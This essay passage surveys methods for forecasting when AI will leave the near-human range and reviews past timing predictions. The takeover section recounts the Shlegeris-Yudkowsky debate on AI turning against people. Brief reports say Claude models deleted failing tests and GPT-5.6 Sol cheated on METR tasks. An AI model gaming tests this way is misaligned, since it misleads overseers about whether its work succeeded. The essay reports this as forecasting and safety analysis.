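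OpenAI's figures support this second view. Its researchers know how to use AI and have good reason to, but its agents still can't finish most of their longer tasks without help. Organisational slowness can't explain much of that, though it probably explains more in an ordinary company, which may have old software, scattered records and managers who have never used an agent.

The two explanations also overlap. A company has to reorganise around today's models because they need written instructions and someone to check their work. If a model could learn by watching, as a new employee does, the company would have less to change. Adoption could then speed up suddenly after years of modest results, so the slow start would be a poor guide to the later pace.

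### A much stronger system among familiar ones

Suppose a company trains a system that is much better at AI research than its own staff. Chips are scarce, and the company gains more by using them for research than by selling access, so its customers keep the previous model. Offices still use AI that does most of a task well and gets the rest wrong, and many firms are still working out how to make money from it. When the company releases the new system six months later, or people find out about it some other way, they see that the familiar models are far behind, even though those models work as well as before.

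Parts of this scenario have already happened. Mythos was in short supply, and most people used weaker models while they waited. The large leap in ability has not happened, and people disagree about whether it will. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts a slower and messier transition, lasting years or even decades after AI modestly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. Better researchers would get more out of each experiment, but they would still have to wait for expensive training runs. Brilliance also doesn't help much with the routine work that makes up a lot of AI research. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether a superintelligent researcher would be three times or a thousand times as productive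 as a person.

The older models' economic record wouldn't settle this in advance. If Yudkowsky is right that a precursor with 95% of the technology can have less than 10% of the effect, the next system could be very powerful even after years of disappointing profits.

### What would a few extra years change?

In the 2025 comments on MIRI's essay *The Problem*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that the length of this period matters. If AI about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and all other remote work exists for several years before anything wildly superhuman, superintelligence would arrive in a very different world from today's. Almost everyone would already have seen that AI is a huge deal. Researchers could study the human-level systems to learn when AI starts working against people, and use them to help make later systems safe.

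Shlegeris still thought AI had about a 35% chance of taking over, and he noted that human-level AI would carry its own risks. One commenter replied that a takeover looked about three times less likely with a three-year window.

The human-level systems Shlegeris describes are much more capable than a model that has just entered the near-human range. No model had met the employee standard on Epoch's staff tasks by late 2026, so the period he has in mind may not have begun. Since GPT-4, people have had some warning, but not yet the research help he hopes for.

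Yudkowsky replied that extra time doesn't remove the hardest step. He imagined people raising a dragon in their city. Everything they know about controlling it comes from when it was too small to burn the city down, and that knowledge has to work the first time the dragon is big enough to do so. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, and having a hundred dragons that mature at different speeds doesn't help.

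Shlegeris agreed that some risk would remain, but said this didn't show that failure was likely. He compared it to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia even though the two places differ in countless ways. He also distinguished when AI starts wanting to act against people from when it could succeed. If the first comes much earlier, researchers can study the problem while AI is still weak. If the first comes much later, they can get help from systems that are more capable than people and still on their side. It is worse if both come at about the same time, which fast progress makes more likely.

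Yudkowsky answered that too many things would change at once. He supposed that two dozen things differ between AI that can't kill everyone and AI that can. Twelve give early signs, and researchers think of another six in advance, which leaves six that nobody expected. If a third of the researchers' solutions fail because of those six, he said, everyone dies.

Another commenter objected that the solutions could back each other up. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-in-three chance of working. People's chance of survival is about 9% if all six have to work, and over 99.8% if any one is enough. Neither number is realistic, because one surprise could defeat several solutions together, but the chance of survival still depends heavily on whether the solutions are backups or parts of a single plan.

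Slower progress gives researchers a chance to deal with the changes one by one. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect two dozen changes at once, since machine learning doesn't usually have that many sudden breaks. Yudkowsky thought several would come close together, such as AI becoming smarter than any one person, then smarter than all of humanity, and writing its own successors. He is right that there has to be a first time when AI could succeed in taking over, however long people have to prepare. But the dragon story doesn't show how different that moment will be from the one before it, and slower progress would probably make the difference smaller.

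Yudkowsky also doubted that people would use the time well. He pointed out that Claude models were already deleting tests that their code had failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had stopped development until they had fixed the problem. Shlegeris said he hadn't claimed that anyone would stop. He had claimed that if careful researchers found fixes for that kind of cheating, checked that they worked and then kept scaling up slowly until AI could replace AI researchers, the fixes would probably hold for one more tenfold increase in effective compute. That is about one year of progress at the growth rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

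## How can the remaining length of the near-human range be forecast?

Forecasters have four main ways to estimate how much longer AI will stay near human level. They can extend a trend, model how AI speeds up AI research, ask experts, or reason only from how long AI has already been near human level. The estimates range from about a year to several decades, partly because forecasters using different methods predict the dates of different events.

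### Extending a trend

Extending METR's time horizon takes a current horizon, a doubling time D and a target length:

date = start + D × log₂(target / current horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours, from April 2026, is a sensible starting point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR was using then. METR estimated the doubling time, D, at about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole record. Two possible targets are a working month of 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings away.

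| Target (at 50% success) | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year | October 2028 | January 2030 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, as it did in early 2026, it would reach a working year in January 2028. Requiring an 80% success rate adds two doublings, because Mythos Preview could complete tasks of only about four hours with that reliability. This makes every date in the table nine to thirteen months later.

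The weakest assumption is that reaching a particular time horizon marks the end of the near-human range. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had been using time horizons to forecast when AI would take over coding. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they looked beyond this measure, partly because they couldn't tell which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. Time horizons also compare AI with skilled people who are new to the job, so even a very long horizon wouldn't show that AI had passed the best people.

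A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between kinds of task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR found that, among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a one-month horizon might therefore still fail at whole categories of month-long work.

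The forecast dates also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy to check with few resources than on METR's tasks, and two or three times lower on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. If D is 131 days, AIs would reach a target horizon about 19 months earlier on the easily checked tasks than on METR's, and four to seven months later on the company tasks.

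Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 20 months of progress.

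The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, AI reaches the working year in February 2028. If each takes 10% more, it gets there in September 2029. METR's tests on models up to early 2025 favoured a constant doubling time over the alternatives it tried, but small departures are hard to detect and can change the forecast greatly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that in one forecasting model, changing the number that controls how doubling times shrink or grow could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

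Records of real work give a much later date. Naam argues that the gap between these extrapolations and what AI does inside companies is growing. In the rough estimates for OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon rose from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months. At that rate, it would double in nearly two years and reach a working month in about 18. That is probably far too slow, since researchers gave the agents harder work over time. Still, anyone who trusts the 2027 dates should be able to explain why the OpenAI trend shouldn't be extended instead.

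### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend ignores the possibility that AI will change the trend. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that includes this possibility. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's intellectual tasks, including research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster.

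The main inputs to Davidson's model are the effective compute AI needs to do every task and how much less it needs to do 20% of them. A 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but AI's help with research shortens that. Davidson's central estimate was about three years from 20% to 100%, then less than a year to significantly superhuman AI.

Anthropic has since published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That figure looks like Davidson's starting point. If AI passed Davidson's 20% mark that summer, it would be able to do every task by mid-2029 and be well past people by mid-2030.

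But Davidson's percentage covers intellectual work in the whole economy, while Anthropic's covers one company that is unusually good at using AI. Anthropic also relied on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. On the other hand, workers in the MIT study had already judged AI's output usable for half or more of their text-based tasks, so the economy might have passed 20% before Anthropic's researchers did. Davidson's model gives a fairly definite length for the passage, but it is hard to say when the passage began.

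One could also extend the trend in Anthropic's figures. If Claude's share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% around February 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at both ends, it will reach 99% around June 2027. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate.

#### The AI Futures Project's forecast

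The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The first part estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. The second adds the effect of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running.

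Two of the milestones matter most here. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, so AI would leave the near-human range when it reached this milestone.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

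The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own help had raised progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up so soon at less than 4%.

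Doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger increase in the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her argument has three steps:

- If computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues imply about 3.2 times.
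- Software research needs experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Tripling progress then takes researchers who work nine times as fast.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as fast.

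In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. The match is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

By the same arithmetic, further acceleration is hard. At the Genewein growth rates, going from twice the old pace to four times would require software to improve about 7.6 times as fast as it used to. Researchers would then need to be about 58 times as fast as without AI, even before allowing for easy ideas running out. That is about two and a half doublings from today's tenfold speedup. This might take a year if the speedup keeps doubling every few months, but if it levels off at 20 times, progress never gets near four times the old pace.

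Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| What they extended or modelled | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up for each point on Epoch's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
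| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves back if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. The five methods agree to within about a year and a half, but most of them rest on recent figures from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, so her analysis isn't fully independent of theirs either.

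The weakest point of all these forecasts is their assumption that AI's research taste will keep improving about as fast as its other abilities. The benchmarks behind the 1.9-fold figure consist of well-specified tests, while models are still poor at deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, works less well when success is slow to confirm, as it is for a new research direction. A company could have AI that runs experiments very well and still need people to choose the field. However, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, and Claude Opus 5.5 had already beaten experts at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*.

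Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR thought much of that material could plausibly be read in more than one way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who takes the findings very seriously, also wants far more concrete evidence.

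In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why it took a METR report to persuade people of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, which is a fair question for forecasters whose estimates moved by a year or more in one quarter.

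### Asking experts

Researchers can survey people directly about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, did so in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI could already carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years and within 30 years.

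| Group | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 10% | 75% |

If the chance per year stays constant between year 2 and year 30, the combined medians of these answers imply a typical wait of about 15 years after AI can do most jobs, at which point the total probability reaches 50%. The wait is about nine years for the people at the conferences on general intelligence and 30 years for the most cited authors.

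The difference matters because about 65% of those from the general intelligence conferences answered, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted some of the conferences, so many respondents knew who was asking. The combined figure of 75% therefore gives extra weight to people who were already interested in the idea.

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2022, and the median answer was a 60% chance within 30 years. They answered before GPT-4 came out, so neither survey reflects what people have learned from AI that does ordinary office work.

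To use these numbers, we have to assume that AI experts know something about a transition nobody has seen. They know how hard current research is, but the length of the interval depends on how well AI will do that research, which no one could observe in 2012. The surveys have an advantage over most forecasts because they ask about the interval separately from the arrival date.

The survey interval may not have begun, either. In late 2026 no model met the employee standard on Epoch's tasks, so it is hard to argue that AI can do most professions as well as a typical person. If AI needs two more years to get there, the combined answers imply that superintelligence is about 17 years away.

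Forecasters have become much more alarmed since then, but Mother Jones reports that the most extreme warnings are still outliers. Even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think the worst dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. The article also describes these people as a small community, so counting how many of them agree would overstate the evidence.

### Using only the time already elapsed

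The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of German politics, and he reasoned that his visit was equally likely to come at any point in the wall's existence. He therefore gave a 50% chance that the wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

If we are equally likely to be at any point in a period, there is a 50% chance that between a quarter and three-quarters of it has passed. The time left is three times the time elapsed at the one-quarter point, and a third of the time elapsed at the three-quarter point.

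December 2026 is about 3.75 years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that AI will stay in the near-human range for another 1.25 to 11.25 years, until some time between March 2028 and March 2038. The middle estimate is another 3.75 years. The 95% range is much wider, from five weeks to 146 years, because the calculation uses so little information.

The rule's only input is an entry date, which people disagree about. The 50% range becomes 2.2 to 19.5 years if we start from GPT-3, and eight months to six years if we start from o1.

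Gott's rule is only reasonable for someone who knows nothing else relevant. It gives a 90-year-old woman a 50% chance of living between 30 and 270 more years, which we reject because we know how long people live. We know less about AI, but we do know that it went from school-level mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis in under two years. That makes it harder to believe we are at a random point in the near-human period, and people may be asking now when it will end because the end looks close.

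Under Gott's rule, the middle estimate of the time left grows by a year for each year that AI stays in the range. Someone watching AI get steadily better would normally expect the time left to shrink. The rule is therefore most useful as a check on other methods, because it shows how much of a confident forecast must come from evidence about the trend.

### Comparing the answers

| Method | What it dates | Answer |
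|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | AI completes software tasks of a working month or year, half the time | July 2027 to January 2030 |
| Davidson's model, with 20% in mid-2026 | AI can do every task, then becomes significantly superhuman | Mid-2029, then by mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | AI goes from doing most jobs to greatly surpassing everyone | About 15 years after it can do most jobs |
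| Gott's rule, from GPT-4 | AI leaves the near-human range | 50% chance between March 2028 and March 2038 |

Some of these answers are compatible, since AI could complete month-long software tasks in 2027 and still trail good designers in 2032. Others conflict. Gott's rule gives about a 22% chance that the near-human period will end before 2028, while Lifland and colleagues give 35–65%, so they need evidence to justify the higher estimate. METR's findings and the recent results in mathematics justify some increase. But 35% seems easier to defend than 65%, because it is only 13 months from December 2026 to the end of 2027 and AI still fails at many ordinary office tasks.

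The old surveys deserve the least weight because they predate nearly all the relevant evidence. Davidson's model is a useful middle case because it includes feedback and still forecasts about four years between today's partial automation and AI that is far better than people. The gap could be much shorter if AI research is automated well before the rest of the economy, which Anthropic's figures suggest is happening.

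### Writing a forecast that someone can score

Many disagreements about timing would be easier to settle if forecasters named the event they are predicting. Mowshowitz notes that "timelines" can mean the date when AI gains some ability, when it takes over AI research, when people can no longer change the outcome, or several other things. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate one forecast so that events could prove it true or false. It also calls for intermediate predictions, so that people can tell before the deadline whether a forecast is on course.

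A forecast about the near-human range needs to specify in advance the tasks, the judge, and what counts as entering and leaving the range. Here is one possible version.

- **Tasks:** Each January, an organiser collects 200 new projects in programming, design, data analysis and research planning. Clients have paid for all of them, they take professionals from two hours to two weeks, and the organiser keeps them private.
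- **Judge:** For each project, a weak but competent worker and one of the best people in the field also do the job. Three clients rank the results without knowing who or what produced them, and the majority decides.
- **Entry:** AI enters the range in the first year when clients rank its work at least level with the weaker worker's on half the projects.
- **Exit:** AI leaves the range in the first year when clients prefer its work to the top professional's on at least 90% of projects in every field.

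The rules must also cover cases that would otherwise cause arguments later, such as whether a private model counts. This version could allow any system that its developer submits, with a cost limit equal to the top professional's fee. Cheating should count as failure, given how much it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The organiser should say in advance what happens if governments or companies pause AI development. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and without a definition of "substantial", forecasters could always blame a missed date on a slowdown.

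The rule for combining results also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was at 58–66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figures, but a forecaster who fixes the rule beforehand doesn't have to defend the choice after seeing the results.

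Forecasters can then give a probability that AI will leave the range by each of several dates, and anyone can score the forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will leave the range before 2028, and another gives 20%. The first scores 0.25 either way, while the second scores 0.64 if AI leaves before 2028 and 0.04 if it doesn't.

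One such result is weak evidence about who forecasts better, so it helps to score many dates and fields separately. A forecaster should also give a range for the time between entry and exit, which anyone can score separately from the two dates.

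## How have predictions of AI timing gone wrong?

People have predicted AI progress both too early and too late. Some of the first AI researchers expected machines to match people within about twenty years, which was decades too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much money it would earn. Leaders of AI companies have still tended to predict too early, though usually by much less than those first researchers did. Many people on all sides have also been too sure of their dates.

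### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines designing better machines would set off explosive progress in science by 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

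The field seems to have had one long spell of overoptimism about human-level AI, rather than the constant overpromising that sceptics often infer from predictions like these. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read histories of the field and tracked down the original sources. He found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow job. A later search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three from between 1971 and 1992.

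Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate some of the famous quotations. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work and in jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. His prediction was therefore less extreme than the quotation suggests, but it was still wrong, because he thought machines would be technically able to do the work.

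Another quotation may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, also one of the field's founders, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is a better guide to what the field believed. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The largest group was right, and the other two groups' predictions were too early.

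### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, the oldest from the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the other 33. The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and also like 15 predictions that had already failed.

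Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently separated the groups using a column that showed whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

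Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for researchers working on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Each group made few predictions, but the preference for dates about twenty years away remained after the correction in every group except the last.

This collection is a poor test of whether people keep saying "twenty years" in every decade without learning much as time passes. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the forecasts in a cleaned-up version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. And a guess of 16 to 25 years wasn't necessarily a bad one in 2012, when it meant 2028 to 2037. Many forecasters now find those dates plausible or even late.

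Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

### A survey that came out about right

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible within five and a half years, and he judged that ten were.

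Grouping Levermore's results by the chance the researchers gave each task shows that the total wasn't right just by luck, with the wrong tasks on the list.

| Chance the researchers gave | Tasks | Feasible in time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and in robotics.

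The result depends on judgement calls. Levermore thought the true number of feasible tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15, and Asterisk, which graded the same list separately, also called the dating "hard and subjective". The wording of the questions mattered too. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of creating a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away, but when it asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

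The forecasts in the 2022 survey look worse than those from 2016. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noted that experts in 2022 put several milestones about five years away, and ChatGPT reached them within months. At least one had already been reached when the survey came out. The commenter suspected that the 2016 experts had been lucky.

### Forecasts that were too late

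The best-known wrong prediction is about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

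The forecasters also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The four errors are closer to one mistake than to four, because the same improvement in language models produced all the results.

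The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies, expecting far too much progress on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

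Christiano and Yudkowsky had also bet on the Olympiad, as a small test of their disagreement about takeoff. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky won, but he also thought a gold medal was unlikely, so the result favours him only by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence about takeoff.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have also moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the expected date went from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

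Several large revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters were slow to take in the evidence, because anyone who expects to keep moving a date earlier should move it now. But we can't yet tell whether these dates are right, and revising a forecast doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong.

The largest errors so far have been in forecasts about mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, experts gave a 60% chance of AI solving or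 helping to solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had expected fast progress in general, but gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Scores for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the 421 participants' median forecasts with what happened.

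| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cyber security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
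| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for one clear miss on cyber security. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was out of date. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, and even tripling in a year from the correct total of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Public concern about AI rose much less than respondents expected.

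AI Digest recruited most of these people through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If enthusiasts tend to exaggerate, this group should have overestimated progress in 2025, but mostly it didn't. Respondents who gave later dates for such machines did about as well on the questions about 2025, so a good record over one year doesn't show whose date for human-level AI to believe. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no relation to how dangerous people thought AI would be by 2100.

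Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low so far, and nobody had to wait until December to find out.

| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard programming contests | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
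| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were more accurate than average for the panel, so most other members missed by more. He made them in a hurry in August 2025. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The time horizon forecast became outdated even faster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

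Forecasters did better on the wider economy. According to Todd, most of them expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

### Company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 on its list and marked only one as correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. It marked the other four as wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021; Elon Musk, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025; Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that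 AI would soon write 90% of code.

Amodei's prediction is the most useful of these because it has a number and a date. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier, so at his own company the prediction came true at most about a year late.

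But Amodei hadn't limited his prediction to Anthropic, which makes one of the best coding models and whose engineers have strong reasons to use it. The share across all software is probably much lower. Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. Amodei was wrong about the industry as a whole on the date he gave, but roughly right about where the most advanced companies were heading.

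Todd thinks this is typical. He finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. Amodei's prediction just about fits, since September 2026 was 18 months after he spoke. The rule may not work for longer forecasts. If leaders are wrong by up to a factor of three, a six-month prediction comes true at most a year late, but a five-year one could be ten years late. Leaders see unreleased models, which should make them more accurate, but they also need to impress investors.

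Altman's prediction is harder to grade, because programmers were using agents by the end of 2025 and nobody has said how many agents have to "join the workforce" for the prediction to count as correct. Loose wording can also make a prediction too easy to get right. The annual State of AI Report (2026) says its prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard came true. The evidence is that Kimi K3 led one ranking, for web development, in July, and the report adds that this wasn't an overall lead.

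### AI 2027 and its revisions

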